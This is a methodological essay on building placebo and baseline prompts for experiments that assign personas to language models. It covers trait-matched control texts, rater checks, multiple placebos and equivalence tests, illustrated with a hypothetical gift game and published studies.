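*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with no persona as its only control. ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played a trust game, in which a sender gives a receiver some of 12 points, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. Each model played without a persona, with a selfish persona and with an unselfish persona. Without a persona, all three sent roughly half their points in the single-round game.

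| Model | Sent as a selfish player | Sent as an unselfish player |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% |

These results support the claim that the instruction as a whole changes what ChatGPT-4 sends. The results when it is told to be selfish and when it is told to be unselfish are 50 points apart. They don't establish that the two instructions work about equally well, even though the default is roughly in the middle. That would require a player with a persona that is neither selfish nor unselfish, which Ou and colleagues didn't test.

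An earlier study by Xie and colleagues gives a hint of what the missing condition might have shown. ChatGPT-4 played the game with 53 personas with names, genders, addresses and other demographic details, and the median amount sent was 70%. Against that baseline, unselfishness would add only 3 percentage points and selfishness would subtract 47. The comparison is weak because it sets a median from one study against averages from another, and because Ou and colleagues used the companies' public chat websites. Still, it is a good reason to run the missing condition.

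The order of the games is another problem. Ou and colleagues ran the games without a persona first, then the selfish and unselfish versions. Because the chat websites keep earlier turns, a model's neutral choices may still have been in its context when it generated a selfish player's choices. Starting a new conversation for every condition avoids this.

Han and colleagues' default prompts also contain no persona. Their weak result for sycophancy is therefore good evidence that the persona text as a whole had little effect on sycophancy, but weaker evidence that agreeableness had little effect. Having a persona might lower sycophancy while agreeableness raises it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers therefore need a placebo to interpret a null result against a no-persona baseline just as much as they do to interpret a positive one.

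### A person without traits

The generic person is an intermediate step between the assistant and the placebo. It divides the persona-presence effect into two parts:

Y(placebo) − Y(assistant) = [Y(generic) − Y(assistant)] + [Y(placebo) − Y(generic)]

The first bracket is the effect of becoming a person who stays in character. The second is the effect of the extra length and the personal details, such as tea and paper books. In the earlier example, the persona-presence effect was −$8. If the generic person gave $37, becoming a person would account for −$6 of that effect and the details for −$2. If the two amounts were reversed, that would be a reason to suspect the placebo's wording, since those details aren't supposed to affect generosity.

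There is little direct evidence on generic people. Ou and colleagues' selfish and unselfish players have no demographic details, but their selfishness is specified, so neither can serve as a generic person. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) come closer in *What Would GPT Click*. They had GPT-4.1 predict where people would click first on images such as website screenshots, and compared the predictions with data from 3,431 real participants. In the main condition, the prompt described the participants' age, gender, education, Big Five profiles and relevant experience. In another, it did not describe them.

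The detailed personas made the answers more believable but didn't bring them meaningfully closer to those of real people. The written answers were also similar across the simulated conditions. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, the main condition's answers scored between 0.86 and 0.96 against those from the other simulated conditions, and 0.70 against the human answers.

This suggests that a nondescript person can sometimes stand in for a detailed one, but the result doesn't carry over easily to trait experiments. Kuric and colleagues measured closeness to human data, and two conditions can be equally far from the human answers while differing from each other. Their prompts described a whole population rather than one character, and they ran each condition once, after pretests had shown little difference between runs. There is also much less scope for personality to affect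 how someone finds the right menu item than how they divide money.

A generic person isn't necessarily average, either. A model told only that it is a person still has to fill in the other traits, and the resulting person may resemble its default assistant. The questions about age, birthplace and siblings from the previous section can show whether the generic person and the agreeable person have different backgrounds.

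### When each baseline is enough

An empty prompt is enough when the product has no system prompt, or when the experimenter wants to know how a persona changes the model's default behaviour. In these cases, the claim should be about the persona text as a whole. An empty prompt is also easy to add to an experiment that already has a good placebo, and it can show that the default behaviour is already close to one end of the scale.

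An assistant prompt is an adequate baseline when the treatment persona is also an assistant. "You are a warm, patient assistant" and "You are an assistant" assign the same role and differ by two words, so researchers can learn a good deal about the effects of warmth and patience by comparing them. When the treatment is a human persona, the comparison also includes the change from assistant to person, and it is better to use several paraphrases of the assistant prompt than one.

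A generic person is an adequate baseline when the trait description is very short. "You are an agreeable person" differs from "You are a person" by little more than the trait word. A placebo is the safer control for a description as long as the agreeable persona in the $100 game, which is 22 words longer than the generic person.

A small pilot with all three baselines can save work later. If their means differ by no more than a margin the experimenter set in advance, the choice among them hardly matters for that model and outcome. Otherwise, the experimenter should report the persona's effect against each baseline, because any single figure would depend on which one was used.

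## Writing a placebo persona

In the $100 game, the tea-drinking placebo and the agreeable persona have the same number of words, but they differ in other ways that a more careful procedure would detect.

### From the trait prompt to the placebo

The trait prompt should be final before anyone writes a placebo for it, because every later edit breaks the match. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* uses a model to turn keywords into a short portrait. If a model wrote the trait prompt this way, the experimenter can run the same method on keywords unrelated to the trait, so that the two texts share the model's style of phrasing.

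The experimenter next lists the features that the placebo should share with the trait prompt: length in tokens, number of sentences, grammatical person, role-play instruction, position, tone and specificity. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Models split text differently, so two prompts of equal length for one model may differ in length for another, and the experimenter should count with the tokenizer of each model tested. Position covers both whether the text is in the system prompt or the user's message and where in that message it comes. Specificity is easy to overlook. Compared with a general tendency such as trusting people easily, a few concrete habits such as drinking tea in the morning might make a character seem more like a particular individual.

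The content has to be unrelated to both the trait and the task, so no detail should change a reasonable guess about how agreeable the person is or how much they'd give a coworker. The tea drinker's details could change both guesses. Tea and paper books suggest someone quiet and educated, and a model might associate such people with kindness or with having money. Facts that are true of nearly everyone are safer because they carry little information about any one person. But Gui and Toubia suspected that models give too much weight to anything a prompt mentions, so even a trivial fact may have some influence.

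The last step in the writing is to go through the trait prompt phrase by phrase and replace each part with something of the same shape. For the agreeable persona, this could give:

> You are a strongly left-handed person. You live and work among other people, you see them daily, and you hear them clearly when they pass you. Stay in character when you answer.

The agreeable persona and both placebos each have 32 words in three sentences, address the character as "you", end with the same role-play instruction and make up the whole system prompt. They differ in other features.

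| Feature | High-agreeableness persona | Tea-drinker placebo | Revised placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree word for the main attribute | "very" | none | "strongly" |
| Mentions of other people | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Specificity | General tendencies | Concrete habits and tastes | General facts |
| Tone | Pleasant | Neutral | Neutral |

Agreeableness concerns how someone treats others, so the agreeable persona mentions people four times before the model reads the question about a coworker. Those mentions alone might increase the gift. The revised placebo mentions people just as often, but only in the background. It can't describe how the character treats them, because almost any description would suggest how agreeable the character is.

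Tone is harder to match. A pleasant detail usually flatters the character or suggests a comfortable life. For example, the second sentence could become "You live and work near lovely gardens, you see them daily, and you smell them clearly when they bloom nearby." This has the right length and a pleasant tone, but it makes the character sound better off and no longer mentions other people. An experimenter worried about tone can run both versions. If the gifts differ a lot between them, the size of the trait effect depends on which version is the control.

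The token counts may still differ by one or two, since "left-handed" probably takes more tokens than "agreeable". Deleting "other" or changing "daily" to "every day" adjusts the count without changing the meaning.

### Looking for trait cues

The person who wrote a placebo is likely to miss cues in it, so it is better to have raters judge it. They should see the agreeable persona, the placebo, the generic person and a few other characters in random order, without being told which is which, and rate how agreeable each one seems on a scale from 1 to 7. They should also guess how much each character would give, since a text with no cues about agreeableness can still contain cues about money.

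The placebo's rating should be close to that of the generic person, not to the midpoint of the scale, because raters may assume that any stranger is fairly nice. If R is the average rating of a text, a simple measure of the problem is:

cue share = [R(placebo) − R(generic)] ÷ [R(high) − R(generic)]

Suppose the raters give the generic person 4.6, the agreeable persona 6.6, the tea drinker 5.1 and the revised placebo 4.7. The cue share is 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 25%, for the tea drinker and 0.1 ÷ 2.0, or 5%, for the revised placebo. If gifts rise in proportion to how agreeable a character seems, using the tea drinker as the control would make the trait effect look a quarter smaller than it is.

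Two or three raters are probably too few. Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, had three people rate how well simulated dialogues matched the personalities described to them. The average of the three agreeableness ratings had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. By the standard formula for how reliability rises with more raters, reaching 0.80 would take about nine. Rating a dialogue is a different task from rating a three-sentence prompt, so these figures are only a rough guide.

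Language models can also be raters, and they tend to agree with each other more. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, four models rated the psychological profiles of simulated people from transcripts, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.91. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The model under test should be one of the raters, in a separate conversation, because its impression of the character is the one that can affect the gift.

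### Four kinds of control text

Besides irrelevant personal details, experimenters have replaced the trait description with neutral boilerplate or another character's profile, or have removed it without a replacement.

| Construction | Version for the $100 game | What it holds equal | What remains besides agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant biography or opinions | The strongly left-handed person | Length, form, human identity, role-play instruction | Tone, and having a marked personality |
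| Neutral boilerplate | A 32-word notice about how the company stores transcripts | Length and position | Human identity, role-play instruction, tone, and having a marked personality |
| Mismatched profile | A very imaginative person | Length, form, human identity, role-play instruction, and having a marked personality | The effects of the other profile's traits |
| Deletion | The generic person | Human identity and role-play instruction | Length, personal detail, tone, and having a marked personality |

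The last column is a reason to use more than one construction. A biography placebo can't show whether gifts change because the character is agreeable or because it has a strong personality of any kind. A mismatched profile can show this, but only if its own traits don't affect the gift.

In their questionnaire experiment, Yeh and colleagues used a control prompt of unrelated statements, such as a belief that pineapple belongs on pizza. The trait prompt described a character as low, middling or high on one Big Five trait and included sample answers to 12 questionnaire items. They blended the two prompts in the same way as they blended the low and high descriptions in their dictator game. As they shifted the weight from the control to the trait prompt, the model's scores matched the intended trait more closely. The reported correlations range from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness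 and extraversion, but the paper describes them in one place as correlations with the blending weight and in another as correlations with the intended trait level.

Blending from the pizza placebo to high extraversion measures the effect of that pole alone, which the dictator game couldn't isolate.

It is hard to find opinions that reveal nothing about a person, and several of the 15 control statements used by Yeh and colleagues could hint at a trait. Someone who prefers working in the morning sounds a little more conscientious than someone who prefers the night, and a taste for new recipes or history documentaries suggests openness. The statement about making public transport free expresses a view about who should pay for whom, which is too close to the subject of a game about dividing money. The opinion about pineapple is also contested, and a character who volunteers several contested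 opinions might seem slightly disagreeable. Yeh and colleagues don't report checking the statements for such cues or matching the control prompts to the trait prompts in length. An experimenter who borrows from the list should run the raters' test on each statement separately.

### Boilerplate in a trading task

*FinPersona-Bench* is a good example of boilerplate because the text served a narrow purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded a single stock for 200 simulated days in a market with no real trend. Its system prompt always contained an aggressive, cautious or balanced investor persona. One condition added nothing else. Another ended each day's message with a short mandate for the persona, such as protecting the principal. The placebo condition instead ended each day's message with a notice that the simulation was for research and that all portfolio values were hypothetical.

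The outcome is the average gap between the portfolio's cash share and the persona's target share, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Persona and cash target | Persona only | With daily boilerplate | With daily mandate | Mandate − boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, 20% | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 | +0.109 |
| Cautious, 100% | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 | −0.220 |
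| Balanced, 50% | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 | −0.060 |

The mandate moved the aggressive investor further from its target and the cautious investor closer to its own. The three differences average only −0.057, which is why the pooled test found no effect. Ignoring their signs, they average 0.130.

*FinPersona-Bench* describes the mandate's effects as an order of magnitude larger than the placebo's, but the table shows this only for the aggressive investor. For the cautious investor, the mandate's effect was about four times as large. For the balanced investor, the placebo had the larger effect, 0.045 against 0.015, though this may well be noise, since the test used five runs of one model in one kind of market.

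The boilerplate could also match the mandates more closely. The paper calls it length-matched, but it has 23 words, while the three mandates have roughly 27 to 33, and a single notice can't match all three. The mandates address the agent as "you", give it orders and put key words in capitals, whereas the notice is a series of legalistic statements. Its content also isn't quite neutral. An agent that has just read that the money is hypothetical could trade less carefully, which would fit the slightly worse results with boilerplate for all three personas. A notice about trading hours or file formats would avoid this problem.

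The paper also tested for persona cues, using a classifier trained to identify the persona from the reasons that agents wrote for their trades. On average, the classifier gave the correct persona a probability of 66.5% when the agent had only the system prompt, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the mandate. The boilerplate therefore didn't make the agents sound more like their personas. This is evidence that the boilerplate contained no persona cues, but the classifier could detect a cue only if the cue changed the reasons that agents wrote.

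An agent can also sound more like its persona without acting more like it. The mandates give agents titles such as "Guardian Investor", and some of the agents' reasons repeat these titles, so copying may explain part of the rise to 87.3%. In a separate test of how often to repeat the mandate, daily repetition raised the classifier's probability for the aggressive persona from 49.5% to 93.5%, but the gap from the persona's cash target grew from 0.202 to 0.329. An experimenter who relied on the classifier alone would have reported better adherence to the persona.

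Boilerplate suits this design because every condition already had a persona, and the experimenters wanted to know whether repeating the mandate had more effect than adding any other text. It is much less suitable as the only control in the $100 game. A notice about transcripts contains neither a persona nor an instruction to stay in character, so comparing it with the agreeable persona would control for little besides length.

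### Profiles that belong to someone else

Meng and Chen built long personas for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each persona had target percentiles for the Big Five traits, a life story, and descriptions of how the character behaves in eight settings, such as work and family. The life story covered education, experiences, social background and cultural tastes. The model then answered a 120-item questionnaire in character. Its score was 100 minus the average gap between the target percentiles and the percentiles from the questionnaire.

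Meng and Chen tested whether the life story mattered for its content or only for its length by comparing the full prompt with two alternatives. One deleted the life story, and the other replaced it with what they call a donor profile, a life story that didn't fit the target personality.

| Life story | Average tokens in prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own | 514.27 | 72.18 |
| Deleted | 285.63 | 55.21 |
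| A mismatched donor's | 513.92 | 55.73 |

The donor prompt was nearly the same length as the full prompt, differing by 2.73 tokens on average, or about half of one percent. It recovered only 0.52 of the 16.97 points lost by deleting the life story, so the drop can't be due entirely to the prompt becoming shorter.

Meng and Chen warn against concluding that length contributed half a point and content the rest, because a donor profile may contradict the target. A character whose targets call for a shy person might get the life story of a confident one, and the contradiction would lower the score by itself. If restoring the length added 5 points and the contradictions took away 4.5, the donor prompt would score about what it did, but length would have contributed ten times that half point.

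Meng and Chen drew the targets evenly from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so a model that placed every character at the 50th percentile on every trait would be off by 30 points on average and score 70. Both control prompts scored about 55, and neither produced a character near average, so a drop from 72 to 55 isn't a drop to a neutral starting point.

A donor with a different trait is less likely to contradict the target than one with the same trait at another level. In the $100 game, the disagreeable persona would be the worst donor, because subtracting its gift from the agreeable persona's gift gives only the high-minus-low contrast. An imaginative persona is a better choice: "You are a very imaginative person. You are curious and playful with ideas, you explore them eagerly, and you drop them quickly when they bore you. Stay in character when you answer." It is 32 words long, like the agreeable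 persona, has almost the same grammar, and describes a real personality.

If imaginative characters are generous, however, this control will understate the effect of agreeableness. Suppose the left-handed placebo gives $35, the imaginative person $38 and the agreeable person $48. Agreeableness then adds $13 over the placebo and $10 over the imaginative person. The $3 difference could come from having any marked personality or from imagination in particular. Testing a person with low imagination helps distinguish these explanations. If that person also gives about $38, it becomes more plausible that any marked personality raises giving, whereas a gift of about $32 would suggest that imagination does.

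### Deleting the trait description

Deleting the persona text requires no new writing and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was, but it changes the prompt's length, its level of detail and sometimes its instructions.

The effect of deleting one part of a persona can depend heavily on which other parts remain. When Meng and Chen deleted the four parts of the life story one at a time, the score fell by 7.1 points without education, 8.0 without experiences, 14.3 without social background and 6.4 without cultural tastes. These drops add up to 35.8 points, more than twice the 17.0 points lost when they deleted all four parts together. They give no margins of error for the individual deletions, but the gap is large enough that treating each drop as that part's contribution is risky.

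*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* creates its "placebo control" by deleting the persona's profile from the prompt. Its seven simulated caregivers have just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis and talk to a chatbot about it. In one set of conversations, the caregiver's prompt specifies levels of ten characteristics, including Big Five traits, coping styles and resilience. The other set omits this profile but keeps the demographics, scenario and task byte-for-byte identical. The deletion also makes the prompt much shorter and removes the instruction to enact the profile, so this isn't a matched placebo.

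The comparison is still good evidence that the content of the profile came through in the conversation. The four model judges saw only the transcripts and estimated each caregiver's profile, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the specified levels. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 with the profile and from 0.29 to 0.41 without it, depending on which model played the caregiver. Extra length carries no information about which caregivers are resilient, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. The instruction to enact the profile might have made the caregivers more vivid, but that would raise the correlation only if it also brought out the right characteristics.

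The same deletion would be a poor control when the outcome is an average, such as how distressed the caregivers sound or how much they write. A longer prompt or an instruction to act out a profile could change either one, whatever the profile contained. The gift in the $100 game is also an average, so an experimenter who only deletes the trait description can't rule out these effects.

The results for caregivers without a profile also suggest a risk in using biographical placebos. Correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 are well above zero, so the scenario and demographic details must have provided some of the information. The judges may have inferred personality from a caregiver's age, job or family, or they may have expected anyone in this situation to be anxious, which happened to fit most of the profiles. Because the correlations combine all ten characteristics, that general expectation could produce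 a positive correlation even if the judges couldn't tell the caregivers apart. Including the profile in the prompt raised the share of estimates in the correct band (low, medium or high) by only 7 to 12 percentage points.

A donor profile would be a stronger control for this experiment. One caregiver could receive another's full profile but keep their own age, job and family, so that the length and the instruction to enact the profile barely change. If the judges recovered the borrowed profile, its content must have shaped their estimates. If their estimates stayed closer to the caregiver's original profile, that would suggest the demographics had more influence.

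## Checking that a placebo is inert, and using many

Raters who can judge whether a placebo sounds agreeable still can't tell whether it changes the gift, because models sometimes respond to details that look meaningless to every human reader. An experimenter therefore has to measure the placebo's effect on the task itself.

### Names, colours and the wrong kind of expert

The best evidence that such details matter comes from tests of accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call a persona irrelevant if its attribute has no bearing on the task and so shouldn't affect whether the model answers correctly. For a maths problem, a person named Gustavo is irrelevant, but a maths expert, a history expert and an uneducated person are all relevant because those descriptions imply something about the person's ability.

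They gave models one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours, and compared accuracy with that of the same model without a persona. If M(p, T) is the accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) is the accuracy with no persona, their robustness measure is the result for the worst persona in the set I:

Robustness(T) = min over p in I of [M(p, T) − M(∅, T)]

Suppose a model scores 70% without a persona and 71%, 69% and 61% with three different names. Its robustness is −9 points, although the average loss is only 3 points. A model that ignores names should have a robustness of zero.

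The experiment tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. The worst name or colour had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the attribute, and accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the most extreme case. Larger models weren't significantly more robust. All nine models are now old, so the losses may be larger or smaller in current ones.

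The worst-case measure overstates the harm of a typical irrelevant detail. If none of the twelve names had an effect, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by luck, at least one would do so in 26% of tasks. For six colours, the figure is 14%, the same as the lowest rate in the results. These figures assume independent tests, but the tests share a baseline and a set of questions, so the true rates are probably lower. Chance therefore can't explain a rate of 59%. A separate regression found that names and colours also lower accuracy on average.

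In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, accuracy was significantly higher with every name or colour in the set than with no persona. This looks like a persona-presence effect, because it doesn't depend on which name or colour the model received.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes, along with two related methods, but these improved robustness only in models with at least 70 billion parameters. The instruction would also be risky in the $100 game, because the model might treat agreeableness as irrelevant to dividing money and ignore it too.

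Irrelevant details could plausibly have more influence in the $100 game than on maths problems, because there is no correct amount to give. Names are also less clearly irrelevant in the game. They suggest a gender and a country, and a model might associate either with wealth or generosity, so a favourite colour is closer to a real placebo.

One candidate placebo for an expert persona is an expert in the wrong field, since the two prompts can have the same form and differ only in the subject. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton School, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They ran six models 25 times on each question. For a physics question, for example, they compared a physics expert with a maths expert and an economics expert.

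None of these expert personas did significantly better than the baseline. However, the system prompt in every condition already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may have reduced the benefit of adding an expert persona.

When assigned the persona of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 runs per question (42%), usually citing a lack of expertise. The persona was therefore not a placebo for this model, because being an economics expert also implied not being a physics expert. The same model did significantly better than baseline, by 9.8 percentage points, as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, and o4-mini did worse with the same persona.

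Refusals can also hide a placebo's effect. If an experimenter discards them, the average gift in the remaining answers might be the same under the placebo and the generic person, even though the placebo made the model refuse 40% of the time. It is therefore worth comparing the share of valid answers as well as the average gift.

Basil and colleagues also found that personas could have large effects on individual questions, in both directions, although most average effects were small. A placebo with no average effect across hundreds of questions could therefore still change the answer in the $100 game, which has only one question. The experimenter should test the placebo with the exact wording of the game.

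### Thousands of placebos in a survey

Survey researchers also have to choose placebos, and they usually can't tell which incidental effects their choice removes or adds. A story about sport might put respondents in a good mood and one about crime might make them anxious, so comparing the same treatment with each story could give different estimates. An experimenter who used only one story wouldn't know how much the choice mattered.

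In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) tried out their advice to average over many placebos so that the peculiarities of individual texts partly cancel out. They generated 5,000 short texts with GPT-2, an early language model trained on news pages, and used them in two experiments with a total of 2,975 respondents. The survey software picked a text at random for each respondent in the placebo group, so the researchers didn't choose which placebo anyone read.

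One experiment measured support for forgiving student loans after respondents read an argument against it. The other measured support for letting the Ku Klux Klan demonstrate at Ohio State University after respondents read a news story that emphasised either free speech or public safety. A pure control group in each experiment read only "Please continue." Porter and Velez's appendix gives the effects in standard deviations of the outcome.

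| Treatment | Effect against pure control | Effect against placebos |
|---|---|---|
| Free-speech story | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Public-safety story | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Student-loan argument | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The public-safety story had a statistically significant effect compared with the pure control but not compared with the placebos. The difference between these two estimates was not significant, which weakens the result. The two Klan stories share the same placebo and control groups, so the two drops of 0.03 count as one piece of evidence.

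These experiments show that the method is practical and that the choice between a placebo and a blank control can affect a paper's conclusion. They are less informative about how much individual placebos differ, because the table pools them all. The results for names and colours are more direct evidence of this, at least for language models.

Averaging over many texts removes the quirks of individual texts but not a bias they all share. If a model tends to write gloomy news stories, for example, the average of 5,000 stories will be gloomy too, so it makes sense to check their sentiment before using them. Respondents also found Porter and Velez's placebos less plausible than the treatment texts, and reading an implausible text could itself have an effect.

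A current model asked for twenty irrelevant personas might produce twenty similar ones, such as pleasant people who drink tea and read books. To reduce this problem, experimenters can have a program combine facts at random from a long list they have already checked for trait cues. They can also use more than one kind of placebo, such as biographies and mismatched profiles, and report the average for each kind separately.

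### How many placebos to use

Each gift under a placebo has two sources of variation. The placebo's own content might raise or lower its average gift, and individual runs vary around that average. Let sb be the standard deviation between the true averages of different placebos, and sw the standard deviation of the runs within one placebo. With K placebos and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall placebo mean is:

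SE = √(sb²/K + sw²/(Kn))

The first term shrinks only when the experimenter adds placebos. The second depends on the total number of runs, Kn, however the experimenter divides them up. Suppose sb is $5 and sw is $20, and the budget is 400 runs. (These figures are invented, like all the gifts below.)

| Placebos | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $5.10 |
| 5 | 80 | $2.45 |
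| 20 | 20 | $1.50 |
| 100 | 4 | $1.12 |
| 400 | 1 | $1.03 |

Using twenty placebos instead of one cuts the standard error by about 70% with the same number of runs. Going from twenty to 400 helps much less, because the variation between runs alone contributes $1. Porter and Velez's design, which randomly draws a new placebo for each respondent, is close to the last row. That is a good choice when a program writes the placebos, but an experimenter who wants raters to check every text might prefer to stop at twenty.

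If an experimenter uses one placebo and calculates the standard error from the 400 runs alone, the result is 20/√400, or $1. This correctly describes the uncertainty about that placebo's own average, but leaves out the uncertainty about whether that placebo is typical, which is five times as large in this example. More runs won't reveal the problem, because one placebo provides no information about sb.

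With several placebos, the simplest correct analysis is to average the gifts for each one and treat those averages as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √K. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give a standard error that is too small.

The averages of the placebos also vary more than sb, because each contains some noise from individual runs. To estimate sb itself, the experimenter subtracts that noise:

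sb² = (variance of the placebo averages) − sw²/n

If the averages of twenty placebos with 20 runs each have a standard deviation of $6.71, their variance is 45. Subtracting 400/20 = 20 leaves 25, so sb is $5. The subtraction occasionally gives a negative number, which means that the placebos differ no more than chance would make them.

Separating the two sources can greatly change the estimate of measurement noise. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) had 120 simulated residents of a fictional Italian town respond to messages about its water network. The noise estimate from running a single resident repeatedly was about half the estimate from comparing different residents.

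More placebos make the estimate of the trait effect more precise, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, the agreeable persona gives $48 and the average placebo $35, a difference of $13. If the experimenter runs the agreeable persona 400 times, the standard error of its average is $1. The 95% interval for the trait effect is then about $3 to $23 with one placebo and $9.50 to $16.50 with twenty.

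These intervals apply only to this particular agreeable persona. For a claim about agreeableness in general, the wording of the treatment is also a source of variation. Suppose results vary as much across descriptions of an agreeable person as they do across placebos. With one description and twenty placebos, the standard error of the trait effect is about $5.30, so most of the benefit of the extra placebos is lost. With twenty of each, it is about $2.10.

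### Why a non-significant difference isn't enough

The difference between a control text's results and a baseline can be non-significant because the experiment is too small, but experimenters often take a non-significant difference as a sign that the text does nothing.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models acted as judges, given either a real explanation, a placebo explanation or a baseline prompt. Their accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% at baseline. For one of the judges, DeepSeek-R1, the placebo multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.875 (p = 0.754), a result that does little to establish that the placebo was inert.

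The data don't establish that the placebo is inert. The standard error was 0.425 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.38 to 2.01. This is consistent with the placebo doing anything from cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half to doubling them.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the placebo changes the outcome by at least some margin m, and requires evidence against that assumption. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −m or lower and the other to rule out a difference of +m or higher. The placebo passes if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lying between −m and +m.

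The natural comparison for this test is the generic person. Comparing the placebo with an empty prompt would count the effect of having any persona against it, although the placebo is supposed to have that effect. A large difference from the generic person suggests that the placebo's length or details are affecting the gift.

In an earlier example, the generic person gave $37 and the placebo $35. Suppose the margin is $3, individual gifts have a standard deviation of $20, and the observed difference stays at −$2 in experiments of different sizes.

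| Runs per condition | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero at 5%? | Inert within $3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$6.65 to +$2.65 | No | Not established |
| 400 | −$4.33 to +$0.33 | No | Not established |
| 2,500 | −$2.93 to −$1.07 | Yes | Yes |

The largest experiment is the only one that shows a significant difference and the only one that establishes that the placebo is inert. These results are compatible because the experiment shows that the placebo has a real effect, but one smaller than $3. An experimenter who relied on significance would have accepted the placebo in the two experiments that were too small to assess it and rejected it in the one that was large enough.

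The margin should depend on the size of the trait effect the experiment needs to detect. A $3 error would change a $13 trait effect by less than a quarter, which might be acceptable, but it would make a $4 effect almost uninterpretable. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the gifts, because almost any placebo can pass if the margin is wide enough.

Degli Esposti registered his criteria before running the experiment with the simulated residents. The criteria covered the responses to a placebo message unrelated to the water network.

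The experimenter also needs to choose the number of runs in advance. With a standard deviation of $20 and a margin of $3, a placebo with exactly the same average as the generic person needs about 960 runs per condition to have a 90% chance of passing. If the experimenter keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the interval fits within the margin, a placebo with too large an effect has extra chances to pass.

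Testing each of twenty placebos this way would take about 19,200 runs, plus those for the generic person, and on average two placebos would fail even if all twenty were perfectly inert. It is enough to test the average of the whole collection, because individual placebos can change the gift by several dollars in either direction as long as those changes roughly cancel out. With 100 placebos, 20 runs of each and 2,000 runs of the generic person, the 90% interval for the difference extends about $1.30 on either side. The collection would pass with an observed difference of up to about $1.70.

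### When a placebo fails

A placebo can fail an equivalence test because its interval is too wide or because its effect is too large. If the interval includes effects both inside and outside the margin, the result is inconclusive and the experimenter needs more data. If it lies entirely outside the margin, the placebo isn't inert for that model and task.

It makes sense to read some of the answers before blaming the placebo's content, because the model may have refused, ignored the instruction to reply with a number, or treated a detail as part of the game. If the cause is in the text, such as a hint about money that the raters missed, the experimenter can write a new placebo and test it on fresh runs. Sometimes no cause is obvious. The next section describes a control with an invented trait label that also had an effect.

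If most placebos in a varied collection differ from the generic person in the same direction, rewriting them one by one is probably a mistake. The model may be responding to the longer description, or to any personal details at all. The agreeable persona also has a longer description, so comparing it with the placebos should remove at least part of that effect. The experimenter should keep the placebos and report both comparisons.

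Dropping the placebos that failed and analysing only the rest biases the estimate. Suppose the true averages of a large collection of placebos follow a bell curve around $35 with a standard deviation of $5, and the generic person gives $37. An experimenter who keeps only the placebos within $3 of the generic person will discard about 58% of them. The rest average about $36.80, so the trait effect falls from $13 to $11.20. Their standard deviation is only about $1.70, which makes the biased estimate look more precise than the original.

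This happens because the cutoff is centred on the generic person's gift rather than the placebos' average. The more strictly the experimenter selects, the closer the placebo average gets to $37, until comparing with the placebos is little more than comparing with the generic person. Selecting on pilot data and estimating the effect with new runs avoids the part of the problem caused by placebos passing or failing by luck. But the placebos that pass still resemble the generic person more than the full collection does.

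Choosing placebos by the size of the resulting trait effect is much worse. Among twenty placebos with the same $5 spread, the lowest would typically average about $25.70. Using only that one would raise the estimated trait effect from $13 to more than $22. An experimenter who is sure that agreeableness has a large effect may do this unintentionally, by looking harder for flaws in the placebos that make the effect look small.

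Rewriting a text after seeing the results carries a similar risk. Degli Esposti meant one message about the water network to be weakly positive, but the simulated residents reacted as if it were negative. Degli Esposti attributed this to the message's mentions of unresolved problems, uncertainty and institutional passivity, and after a redesign the messages came out in the expected order. The diagnosis is plausible, and Degli Esposti reports the failure openly, but the expected order is weaker evidence that the method works because one message was redesigned to produce it.

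Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by deciding what counts as an acceptable placebo before they collect any gifts. At that stage they can discard a text that raters found agreeable or that has the wrong length, because neither decision uses the outcome. After the gifts are collected, every placebo that met those rules should stay in the main estimate. If one later turns out to contain an obvious mistake, the experimenter can report a second estimate without it next to the first.

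## Describing a trait without naming the measured behaviour

A placebo can control for a persona's length, role-play instruction and human identity, but not for an instruction inside the trait description. If the agreeable persona in the $100 game called the character generous and cooperative, a larger gift might only show that the model follows instructions. The left-handed placebo doesn't contain those words, so subtracting the gift the model makes under that placebo doesn't remove their effect.

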